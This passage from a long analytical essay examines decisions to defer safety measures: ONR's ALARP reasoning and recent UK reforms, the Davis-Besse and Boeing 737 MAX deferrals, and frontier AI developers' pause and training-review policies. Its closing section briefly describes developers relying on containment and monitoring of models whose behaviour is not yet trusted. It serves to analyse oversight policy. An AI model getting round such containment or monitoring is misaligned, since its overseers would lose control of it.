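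Finally, the reviewer asks when the estimate expires. At a failure probability of 0.001, the second pump is worth £135,000 for each year the plant has left, including the factor of 3. This reaches £2 million after almost fifteen years, so the owner can refuse the pump if the plant will close in ten years but not if it will close in fifteen. Permission to wait should lapse if the owner extends the plant's life by five years, or after events such as a failed start or a rise in the number of emergencies. An owner who can't name a date or an event is asking to refuse the measure permanently, and the reviewer should calculate the benefit over the plant's whole remaining life.

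### Conservative and best-estimate analysis at ONR

ONR wants operators of complex, high-hazard sites to use both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. In deterministic analysis, which ONR calls design basis analysis, engineers choose a set of faults that the plant must survive. They assume unfavourable conditions, such as very hot weather, a weak pump and a safeguard that is out of action, and calculate whether the fuel stays within its limits. The analysis is deliberately conservative and gives a yes or no for each fault. Probabilistic safety analysis, ONR's name for probabilistic risk assessment, combines the frequencies of faults with the failure probabilities of safeguards to estimate how often accidents will happen. ONR uses it to get closer to a best estimate of the risk.

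The deterministic and probabilistic analyses make up for weaknesses in each other. The deterministic analysis doesn't use the pump's failure probability, so a tenfold error in that figure doesn't affect it. But it doesn't show which faults contribute most to the risk, or how likely several safeguards are to fail at once. The probabilistic analysis shows both, if the reliability estimates are sound. The same oversight can easily leave a fault out of both analyses, in which case neither helps.

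The inspector compares the results with ONR's nine numerical targets, each of which has a Basic Safety Level and a Basic Safety Objective. Some targets are radiation doses and others are accident frequencies. If the risk is above the Level, ONR expects urgent action. Between the Level and the Objective, its attention depends on the size of the risk and the quality of the safety case. Below the Objective, it doesn't usually look for further improvements.

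Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report of a government taskforce, explains where some of the numbers come from. The average person in Britain receives a radiation dose of about 2.7 millisieverts (mSv) a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. For people outside a nuclear site, the Level for normal operation is the legal limit of 1 mSv a year. The Objective starts from HSE's view that a one in a million chance of death per year is broadly acceptable for the public. The standard model assumes that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5 percentage points for every 1,000 mSv. Dividing one in a million by that rate gives an Objective of 0.02 mSv a year, a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight.

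These levels help ONR decide where to spend its time, so the operator's own estimate partly determines how closely ONR checks it. An optimistic reliability figure can put a plant below the Objective, and ONR is then less likely to do the work that would expose the error.

### Stacked caution

A conservative estimate can also mislead. Suppose an operator calculates the yearly dose to a neighbour by multiplying five numbers: the amount of radioactive gas produced, the share that gets through the filters, the share that reaches her house, the time she spends there and the dose per unit breathed in. The best estimate of the dose is 0.004 mSv. Each of the five numbers has a 5% chance of being more than twice its best estimate. To be safe, the operator doubles all five, which sets each at its 95th percentile.

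This multiplies the result by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, and gives 0.128 mSv, more than six times the Objective. But the five numbers are unlikely to be that high at the same time. If they vary independently along lognormal curves, the spread of their product on a scale of multiples is √5, or about 2.24, times the spread of one number. The 95th percentile of the dose is therefore

0.004 × 2^2.24 = 0.004 × 4.7 = 0.019 mSv

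which is just below the Objective. The operator's figure is nearly seven times higher, and the true dose has only about a one in 8,500 chance of exceeding it. He set out to be 95% sure and has ended up 99.99% sure, probably without noticing.

Stacking also makes hazards hard to compare. Suppose the neighbour also receives a dose from a storage tank, and only one input for that dose is uncertain.

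| Source of the dose | Best estimate (mSv) | Inputs set at the 95th percentile | Figure in the safety case (mSv) | True 95th percentile (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas from the chimney | 0.004 | Five | 0.128 | 0.019 |
| Storage tank | 0.012 | One | 0.024 | 0.024 |

According to the safety case, the chimney gives the exposed person about five times the dose that the tank does, so the operator will probably spend money on better filters. In fact, the tank gives her three times the dose that the chimney does.

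Before removing this kind of padding, a reviewer has to check that the inputs are independent. If the logarithms of the five inputs had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile would be about fifteen times the best estimate instead of 4.7 times. If they were perfectly correlated, the factor of 32 would be correct.

### The criticism of ONR

Economists had already examined ONR's effect on costs at ONR's request. In *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, a study by the consultancy NERA, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) called ONR "an impressive safety regulator" and thought its overall benefit couldn't sensibly be expressed in money. They concentrated on individual decisions and recommended that ONR learn more about the costs it imposes, take economic advice and refine its guidance on gross disproportion.

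ONR (2018) accepted the recommendations. It saw value in comparing operators' cost estimates before a decision with what the work cost afterwards, which would audit the cost side of the calculation. But it refused to consider arguments that fundamental safety principles or established good practice cost too much. It also expected that some operators would rather follow good practice than pay for an economic argument.

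The government's taskforce was much harsher. Fingleton concluded that regulators often make overly conservative and costly decisions, and that regulators and operators had both come to stress "as low as" more than "reasonably practicable". Operators still made most of their ALARP arguments without numbers. Many did extra work because they thought it would cost less than arguing with the regulator.

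One of Fingleton's examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi wanted to build in Britain. During ONR's assessment of the design, Hitachi added expensive filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit, the filters cut a neighbour's dose by 0.0001 mSv a year, which under the standard model would prevent one fatal cancer for every 200 million people exposed for a year. In another example, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million by successfully arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection on a new building. Operators are sometimes at fault too. One told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing partly because the regulator would not have liked it, though the regulator said nobody had asked about it.

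Fingleton doesn't cite the evidence behind these case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, so the case studies are difficult to check. The strongest part of the criticism concerns very small radiation doses in normal operation. ONR's own principles say that new estimates of the risk didn't prompt the 2006 reductions in the dose Objectives. This is good evidence that the Objectives are stricter than they need to be to protect health, but it isn't evidence that operators underestimate the reliability of their pumps. Fingleton accepts that the targets don't all have the same problem and that some reflect the possibility of a severe accident. An operator could well spend too much on filters while overestimating the reliability of its emergency pump.

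Before the final report came out, ONR (2025) defended its role in a submission to the taskforce, supporting the government's plans for new reactors but emphasising the importance of independent, robust assessment. When the government published its reform plan in March 2026, ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, welcomed it and said that ONR would keep its "cornerstone principles", according to Business News Wales' *Plan to Overhaul Nuclear System 'Will Speed up Building'*.

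### Changes to the guidance

ONR published the latest issue of its ALARP guide in October 2025, a month before the taskforce's report, and the revisions didn't change any concepts. In November the UK government published nine principles for applying ALARP, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025). In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its full response to the taskforce, the government accepted that the 0.02 mSv target was overly conservative. It promised a panel of experts to define terms such as "broadly acceptable" for the nuclear industry by June 2026, but didn't change the legal dose limits or the standard radiation model.

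Minhinick (2026) notes in *Building our nuclear nation* that the government also softened some of the proposals. The taskforce wanted Parliament to replace the gross disproportion test with simple proportionality, but the government instead promised to define gross disproportion in law by the end of 2026. Fingleton reports that the disproportion factor is already 1 in practice for a new plant at the Objective, compared with 10 at the Level. If the pump's owner could use a factor of 1 instead of 3, his break-even failure probability would rise from 0.0015 to 0.0044. His estimate could then be more than four times too low before the decision changed, although the pump would be no safer.

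Under another proposal, ONR could consider economic growth, climate and national security, which it says it can't lawfully weigh at present. Barristers writing in 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) ask how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence. For deferrals, the concern would be that ONR could have a reason to want the plant running while also judging whether the operator's estimate is too optimistic.

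ONR proposed new versions of the levels in July 2026. The document accompanying its draft principles (ONR, 2026) replaces numerical targets with "risk indicators" and Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". This answers Fingleton's complaint that people treat an "objective" as a requirement, though new names won't help if inspectors and operators keep using the numbers as before. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). ONR has also published a policy explaining that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law doesn't prescribe. The policy is meant to make regulation more efficient without lowering standards.

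American regulators are moving in the same direction. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. If regulators remove margins from other parts of a safety case, an error in a reliability estimate is more likely to affect the outcome, so the estimate needs closer checking.

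The British reforms are behind schedule. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, so ONR was revising its guidance before the government had settled what counts as an acceptable risk.

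## Davis-Besse and the Boeing 737 MAX: two deferrals audited afterwards

In the spring of 2001, the owner of the Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina found large cracks in several nozzles, the tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. Davis-Besse had 69 such nozzles. Most held control rods, which operators lower to stop the nuclear reaction. Plants had reported cracked nozzles since the 1980s, but those cracks ran along the nozzle and grew slowly, while the cracks at Oconee ran around it. A nozzle that cracks far enough around can snap. The pressure inside the reactor then shoots it out of the lid, and cooling water escapes through a hole two to four inches wide.

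The NRC ranked American reactors by how long and how hot they had run compared with Oconee, and put Davis-Besse in the most susceptible group. All the owners in that group agreed to inspect by 31 December 2001, except those of Davis-Besse and D.C. Cook unit 2. Cook got until mid-January because it had already been shut down for about a month that autumn.

### The order that the NRC drafted and dropped

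The NRC had good reasons to expect cracks at Davis-Besse. GAO reports that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and that a FirstEnergy manager agreed that both were likely at his plant too. The plant's operating rules allowed no leaks from this part of the reactor. But in what GAO called a Catch-22, nobody could confirm a leak without shutting down the plant, and the NRC decided that it couldn't order a shutdown based on cracks at other plants.

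In mid-September the NRC's staff judged that the plant met only one of the five safety principles in the agency's guidance. The plant complied with the inspection rules, but those rules let owners leave insulation in place above the lid, so inspectors couldn't see every nozzle. The staff therefore doubted that the plant had enough layers of protection, safety margin or monitoring. They also thought the estimated risk was close to unacceptable and highly uncertain.

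The NRC drafted an order to close the plant. It had issued only one such order to an operating plant, in 1987, after control-room staff at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania fell asleep on duty. At the end of November it told FirstEnergy that the draft had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could offer anything to change the NRC's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002, to run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, and to name an operator who would start the emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing", because running the reactor slightly cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack.

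The staff discussed the offer on 28 November. According to GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering who reviewed the decision, a senior manager named Brian Sheron asked whether the staff could accept operation until 16 February. Three people objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until that date, and nobody did. The second question shifted the burden of proof to the objectors, since an engineer with too little evidence to call the plant safe could also have too little to call it unsafe. The NRC accepted the offer within days.

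The consultants traced part of the problem to the deadline. Sheron told them there was nothing magical about 31 December and that it could as easily have been the end of February or March. When FirstEnergy challenged the date, the NRC had no analysis to defend it and felt it had to prove the danger.

### How the NRC reached five in a million

The NRC estimated the increase in core damage frequency (the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year) by multiplying two numbers. The first was the initiating frequency, or how many times a year a nozzle would snap off. The second was the chance that the emergency cooling would then fail and the core would overheat.

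FirstEnergy had already estimated the initiating frequency. It started from 16 leaking nozzles at five similar reactors and assumed that all the leaks had begun in the last two fuel cycles, each a year and a half long. That gave about 1.1 leaks per reactor per year over 15 reactor-years (5 × 2 × 1.5). It then allowed for the chance that inspectors had missed a leak and the chance that a crack would grow until the nozzle failed. The result was 0.0026 a year, or one snapped nozzle in about 390 years.

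The NRC kept the company's rates for crack growth and failure. But the records of the 1998 and 2000 inspections were so poor that the agency treated those inspections as if they had provided no information. This was sound, because a reviewer shouldn't count a test it can't verify. The change raised the frequency to 0.034 a year, thirteen times the company's figure.

An NRC analyst, Jin Chung, then reduced the estimate from 0.034 to 0.02. The NRC explained in 2004 that he did this to "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics". If the 75th percentile describes the whole figure, 0.034 was only mildly conservative, because the true frequency had a one in four chance of being higher.

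For the second number, the NRC used FirstEnergy's 0.0027, or about one failure in 370. A separate study by an Idaho government laboratory had produced nearly the same figure, 0.0025. The calculation was then

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year

or 54 in a million. Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, so the added chance of core damage during the delay was 7 in a million. The NRC recorded it as 5 in a million.

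| Estimate | Snapped nozzles per year | Added core damage per year (in a million) | Added chance over seven weeks (in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | 0.0026 | 7 | 0.9 |
| NRC, before the cut | 0.034 | 92 | 12 |
| NRC, after the cut | 0.02 | 54 | 7 |
| NRC, as recorded | 0.02 | 54 | 5 |

The consultants noted that the last step amounts to treating seven weeks as a tenth of a year. The NRC also told GAO that it had lowered 5.4 to 5.0 to account for uncertainties. The change is small, but accounting for uncertainties should have raised the figure.

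### Which limit applied

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC judges a change to a plant's licence by how much it increases the core damage frequency. The NRC generally refuses an increase of 10 in a million a year or more. It may agree to an increase of between 1 and 10 in a million after further analysis, and it generally agrees to a smaller one without that analysis. The delay's increase of 54 in a million was more than five times the threshold for refusal. It would also have roughly doubled the plant's existing risk, which earlier studies estimated at 40 to 66 in a million a year.

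FirstEnergy's figure of 7 in a million falls in the middle band. The plant reaches the limit of 10 in a million at about 0.0037 snapped nozzles a year (10 in a million divided by 0.0027), so it passes if the true risk is no more than about 1.4 times FirstEnergy's estimate. Whether the plant passed therefore depended on whether the old inspections deserved any credit.

In its reply to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC called the comparison factually wrong (NRC 2004). It said that 54 in a million was an intermediate figure for a plant that ran a whole year without an inspection, which nobody had proposed. The NRC calculated that the increase averaged over the year, with no added risk after February, was about 5 in a million a year, inside the guide's acceptable range. Without this averaging, it argued, a seven-week delay would score the same as a year-long one.

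GAO's consultants compared the NRC's method to averaging the speed of a driver who goes 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time and keeps the car in a garage otherwise. His average speed is 10 miles an hour, so by that method he would not get a ticket. They added that averaging the risk over ten years of future operation would make the figure negligible. GAO also found no sign of the averaged figure in the agency's records before February 2004, by which time the consultants had already challenged the estimate.

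The NRC is right that the length of a delay matters, and the consultants agree. They would compare the chance of an accident during the delay with a limit written for such periods. The NRC's guide for short relaxations of a plant's operating rules set a limit of 0.5 in a million, and the chance of an accident during the Davis-Besse delay was at least ten times that. The agency replied that this limit covers only equipment that is temporarily out of service. GAO had included the limit because an NRC official cited it as guidance the staff had used.

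Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute is harder to dismiss as too strict, because the institute is an industry body. It requires measures to manage an added risk of, for example, 5 or 7 in a million, and it rules out any decision that adds more than 10 in a million. The NRC's estimate before Chung's cut was 12 in a million. The estimate meets the industry's limit if the initiating frequency is about 0.028 a year or lower. Chung's cut lowered that frequency from 0.034 to 0.02, so a change that the agency could later explain in only one phrase was enough to move the delay from forbidden to allowed.

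Even on the NRC's reading, 5 in a million a year is in the range where its guide calls for further analysis. NRC officials said they accepted the risk because it was temporary and because they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. Under ONR's rule that a short duration can't be the only justification, they would have had to give a fuller one.

### What the consultants found in the estimate

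The NRC had done no uncertainty analysis. Its staff told GAO's consultants that they believed the result was accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3", but didn't explain why. An error of a factor of 1.5 would have been enough to take the estimate of 7 in a million past the industry's limit of 10 in a million. The consultants thought the true uncertainty was so large that the estimate had little value.

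Nobody could say with confidence where the initiating frequency came from. The consultants interviewed about a dozen people who had worked on the decision. Some credited FirstEnergy, some its contractor Framatome, and others William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory. Shack had done an extensive analysis, but the NRC set it aside as preliminary. Agency documents still cited him as the source of a figure that didn't match the ones he had supplied.

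The second number, the Idaho study's 0.0025 chance of core damage after a nozzle failure, came almost entirely from failure of the pumps that recirculate cooling water. An operator has to line up and start those pumps correctly, and the study put the chance of an error at 0.001. That figure is hard to support for someone acting under stress. If the true figure were 0.01, core damage after a nozzle failure would be more than four times as likely, and the seven-week risk would be about 30 in a million.

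FirstEnergy's promise of an operator to start the emergency cooling was therefore the only part of its offer that NRC staff thought would reduce the risk much. After approving the delay, the NRC learned that the company had never planned to give anyone that job alone, but to add it to an operator's regular duties. The agency could have found this out beforehand by asking for the shift roster.

The NRC also kept almost no record of its reasoning, although its own rules required one detailed enough for outsiders to scrutinise. It didn't document the meeting at which it made the decision. A year later it sent FirstEnergy a written assessment, which said the delay met the safety principles but didn't fully explain how. The officials GAO interviewed disagreed about how much the estimate had influenced the decision. One had relied on it heavily, and another had ignored it. The NRC's inspector general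 concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files to settle the matter.

GAO did not say that the decision was wrong. It said that, without guidance or records, it couldn't judge whether the decision was reasonable.

### What the inspection found

When FirstEnergy inspected the lid in March 2002, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid and found three cracked nozzles. The number and size of the cracks matched the NRC staff's predictions, so the analysis was about right on cracking.

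FirstEnergy's model left out four nozzles at the centre of the lid because a contractor thought they couldn't develop the dangerous kind of crack, which runs around a nozzle's circumference. The cracked nozzles were 1, 2 and 3, all at the centre, and one had begun to crack this way.

The cavity was next to one of the control rod nozzles and went through all six inches of the steel lid. The exposed lining was about a fifth of an inch thick and was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. It had bulged slightly and begun to crack. An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years.

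Neither FirstEnergy's estimate nor the NRC's included corrosion. The NRC's staff believed that hot water escaping from a crack would flash into steam and leave a dry, harmless powder. GAO's consultants explained that this was unsafe to assume because, as some of the water evaporates, the rest becomes more acidic and boils less easily. In a cracked nozzle, the leaking water also travels six to eight inches through a narrow gap, which gives the acid plenty of room to concentrate against the steel.

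Published tests had measured how fast such acid corrodes steel. A 1987 study by Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, found that it could corrode more than four inches a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, reported similar tests in 1998. An NRC official said the staff hadn't considered the 1998 results because the institute had never submitted them. The institute said it hadn't submitted them because the NRC charges a fee for submissions, and added that the report was well known anyway.

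NRC's better defence was that six similar plants had found leaking nozzles with small amounts of dry powder and no corrosion. The agency believed that FirstEnergy had cleaned the lid at earlier shutdowns, and it holds that severe corrosion requires a long leak onto a lid caked with old deposits. The law also required FirstEnergy to give NRC complete and accurate information, and the agency's own task force later found that the company's 2001 answers were inconsistent with the evidence it gathered. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to resolve a federal criminal case over those answers. Even so, a reviewer who refused to rely on the inspection records from 1998 and 2000 had little reason to trust the same company's statement that it had cleaned the lid.

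The NRC later recalculated the risk for the year before the discovery with the damage included. It also counted design faults in the high-pressure cooling pumps and possible clogging of the sump that collects spilled water for reuse (NRC, 2004). NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

This is 1,200 times the figure the agency used in 2001, but the two don't cover the same period or the same faults. If the later risk is spread evenly over the year, seven weeks account for about 8 in 10,000, which is still about 160 times the 2001 figure. The second number in the NRC's calculation, 0.0027, described the emergency cooling, which includes the pumps and the sump. It was therefore probably too low as well, for reasons unrelated to the nozzles.

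The consultants noted that nobody had presented a cost-benefit analysis, but a rough one is possible. FirstEnergy spent about $23 million on replacement power during a 42-day shutdown in 2000. If stopping on time in December would have cost the same, then at a risk of 7 in a million it was worth the money only if a core-damage accident would cost more than $3 trillion, so the delay looks reasonable. At a risk of 8 in 10,000, the accident would have to cost only about $29 billion. Not every damaged core releases radiation, and many accidents would cost less than that, but Fukushima has cost Japan several times more, so the delay looks hard to defend at the higher risk.

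### How close the lid came to bursting

The lining held at the reactor's operating pressure of 2,185 pounds per square inch, but the parties disagreed about how much longer it would have held.

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| NRC memo, early 2003, using calculations by Oak Ridge National Laboratory | The cavity could have held twice the operating pressure, and at least twelve months remained |
| Study commissioned by FirstEnergy | The lining could have held more than 5,000 pounds per square inch |
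| Oak Ridge tests on a spare lid, later in 2003 | Two linings burst, one at 2,000 and one at 2,700 pounds per square inch |
| NRC preliminary analysis, May 2004 | The lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months |

The physical tests gave much worse results than the calculations. They used a real lid with a cavity cut into it, so they included the weld between the lining and the thicker steel, which was weaker than the metal on either side. One of the two test pieces failed below the pressure at which Davis-Besse had been running. Two tests are too few to estimate a probability, and a machined cavity isn't the same as a corroded one, but the results rule out the claim that a rupture was not credible. A critical report published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, said that the lining alone had prevented a major accident, but this doesn't account for the emergency cooling.

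By the NRC's shortest estimate, the lid would have lasted until about the middle of April. FirstEnergy had first asked to run until 31 March, which would have left about two weeks to spare. The NRC points out that it would have found the same corrosion if the plant had stopped in December. The delay therefore didn't cause the damage, but it exposed the public to the danger for seven more weeks.

The shutdown lasted two years and cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, compared with about $60 million for an ordinary refuelling stop.

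### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it, and it could act again each time the pilots corrected it. The remaining safeguard was the crew, who had to recognise the problem among several alarms and switch off the motors that moved the horizontal tail.

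On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, ordered airlines to add instructions for this situation to the flight manual. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a permanent fix to the software. Pilots using the revised manual were the safeguard that was supposed to make this deferral acceptable.

In early December FAA engineers forecast about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. A second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later. The public learned of the analysis that December, when the House Transportation Committee released it at a hearing.

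The forecast covers decades of flying by thousands of aircraft, most of which Boeing hadn't yet built, while the decision in December 2018 concerned a few months and a few hundred aircraft. Suppose that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, each flying for thirty years, and that the faults would be spread evenly over that time. If crews fail in one response out of 100, fifteen accidents imply about 1,500 false activations, or roughly one for every 96 aircraft-years of service. At that rate, 350 aircraft flying for five months should have about 1.5 activations. The table shows how the risk changes with the assumption about crews.

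| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Chance of at least one in five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 14% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 53% |

The estimated crash risk is almost proportional to the crews' assumed failure rate, so a reviewer would have checked that rate first. A 1.5% chance of another crash in five months is already high for an airliner. If the FAA had been willing to accept a 5% chance, the break-even failure rate would have been about one crew in 30, only about three times the assumed rate.

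The evidence that 99 in 100 crews would recover was thin. When the FAA did its analysis, only two crews were known to have faced the fault in service, both in the same Lion Air aircraft. On the evening before the crash, a crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit. The next crew flew without him and crashed. If only 1 in 100 crews failed, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be about 2%.

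The FAA could answer that neither of those crews had the new instructions. The instructions might well have raised the success rate, but nobody had measured by how much. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after the directive, switched off the motors as it told them to. But by then the aircraft was going so fast that turning the tail's control wheel by hand was extremely hard, and they later switched the power back on. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian investigation had said too little about the crew's mistakes, such as leaving the engines at high power. That dispute matters for assigning blame but hardly for the reliability estimate, which should count every crew that would lose the aircraft, including those that make mistakes under pressure.

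The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's design analysis still assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests for certification had not reproduced the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off along with MCAS. The tests checked whether pilots could handle a moving tail, but not while they were also being warned that their speed and altitude readings were wrong.

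Boeing maintained that its own safety review and the FAA's had found the reinforced pilot procedures sufficient until the new software was ready. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the second crash, told the committee that the outcome was not satisfactory. The agency had treated its forecast as a reason to require a permanent fix, but not to stop flights in the meantime.

### What a review at the time would have needed

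The two estimates failed for different reasons. At Davis-Besse, the estimate for snapped nozzles may have been reasonable, but the model included no path from a leak to a hole in the reactor lid. A tenfold margin on the 0.02 estimate would still have closed the plant, and the damage would then have been found by accident. The FAA's engineers modeled the right path, since an aircraft had just crashed that way, but their estimate for it was wrong.

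A reviewer could have tested the FAA's number by putting airline crews who had read the new instructions into an engineering simulator that reproduced all the alarms, without telling them which fault to expect. Confirming the 99 in 100 success rate would have been slow and expensive, because it would have taken about 300 crews without a failure. Discovering that the rate was badly wrong would have taken far fewer. If half of all crews fail, the chance that ten crews all succeed is only about one in 1,000, and a reviewer could have run ten crews in a few days.

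Testing the NRC's assumption directly required shutting down the reactor, which was the step in dispute. But there was plenty of indirect evidence. FirstEnergy had photographs from 2000 of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. It had cleaned the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, after years in which they seldom needed it. The unexplained leak rate had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. That was well under the limit of one gallon a minute, but the leak beside the cavity was probably only 0.025, far too small to exceed the limit.

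The NRC's resident inspectors knew about most of this. An agency manager told GAO's consultants that he didn't believe headquarters had contacted the resident inspector, and that resident inspectors rarely offered substantive help on such questions. A corrosion specialist who saw both the photographs and the cleaning records would probably have recognised the danger. The model didn't include corrosion, so nobody at headquarters asked for the photographs or the records.

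To review either decision properly, a reviewer would have needed a written list of assumptions, with a source for each, before anyone accepted the delay. The reviewer would also have needed the right to demand raw records and tests instead of summaries, and help from someone who understood corrosion or how pilots behave under pressure. Time was short in both cases. The NRC settled with FirstEnergy within days of the company's final offer, and the FAA was deciding about aircraft that were already in the air. The rule for what to do when checks were unfinished therefore mattered as much as the checks. Davis-Besse kept running and the 737 MAX kept flying unless the regulator could show that they were unsafe. If the operators had had to show that waiting was safe, an untested assumption would have been a reason to stop.

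## The reliability assumptions behind frontier AI decisions

Frontier AI developers often have to decide, mostly without a regulator, whether to go ahead before a safeguard is finished. A developer may release a model before its filters against misuse are strong enough. It may let staff use a model for research before it finishes checking the model's behavior, or continue a training run while engineers close gaps in the system that contains the model.

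Anthropic has postponed some launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Such delays make the news, but when a company goes ahead, the only public record may be a line in which it judges the remaining risk to be low. Developers' own rules therefore matter, because they determine how much evidence a company needs before it goes ahead or stops.

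### When Anthropic will pause

Anthropic wrote that its original 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". This resembled ONR's refusal to accept a risk above its published levels.

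Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. It now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that can largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their standard.

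These promises do not apply when competitors are close and at least one of them is careless, or when the evidence about competitors is unclear. Anthropic therefore has to establish certain facts before it is obliged to stop. At Davis-Besse, the burden of proof also ended up on the people who wanted a shutdown.

Anthropic softened this in April by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The statement also appears in the July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which changed the test for a highly capable model. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible reason. It illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, a ninefold gain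 overall. At twice that rate, the gain would be 81-fold. Under the July wording, steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI tools.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders could not have predicted from the written definition which month the company would choose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written before the announcement, found it plausible that models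 from July had crossed an early-warning threshold.

Whether Anthropic must now delay depends on whether it has a clear lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes clear evidence of a lead unlikely. He still announced on 30 November that the first stage of training for the next model would move from November to January, or later if safety work hasn't progressed enough, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

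An Anthropic employee who pushed for the new policy writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its promises, and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its promises were binding. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily for as long as it would have under a promise, but if it decides not to, nobody outside can point to a rule it has broken.

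### OpenAI's conditions for continuing a training run

Under the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, safety documentation "should be required before continuing" a training run, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that after the team writes the safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate risk estimate, to which the training team must respond. Senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can then veto the run.

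The guidelines also call for OpenAI to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody finds a new flaw, such as a security hole, that could undermine the safety case. Davis-Besse's permission to operate had no such expiry condition, because it did not depend on what the plant's inspectors were seeing.

OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them, and everyone with a veto works for the company. They could easily disagree about whether a case is strong enough, because OpenAI hasn't set a numerical target. Still, requiring the training team to write down its assumptions and answer a critic would have improved both decisions in the previous section.

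By November, OpenAI had introduced safety reviews before employees start using a model and again before outside customers do. During research the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. It relies more on the model's own good behaviour later, when the model has more access. Deferring work on a model's behaviour can therefore be reasonable while containment holds, but much less so once the model is running on customers' computers.

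### The costs that developers count

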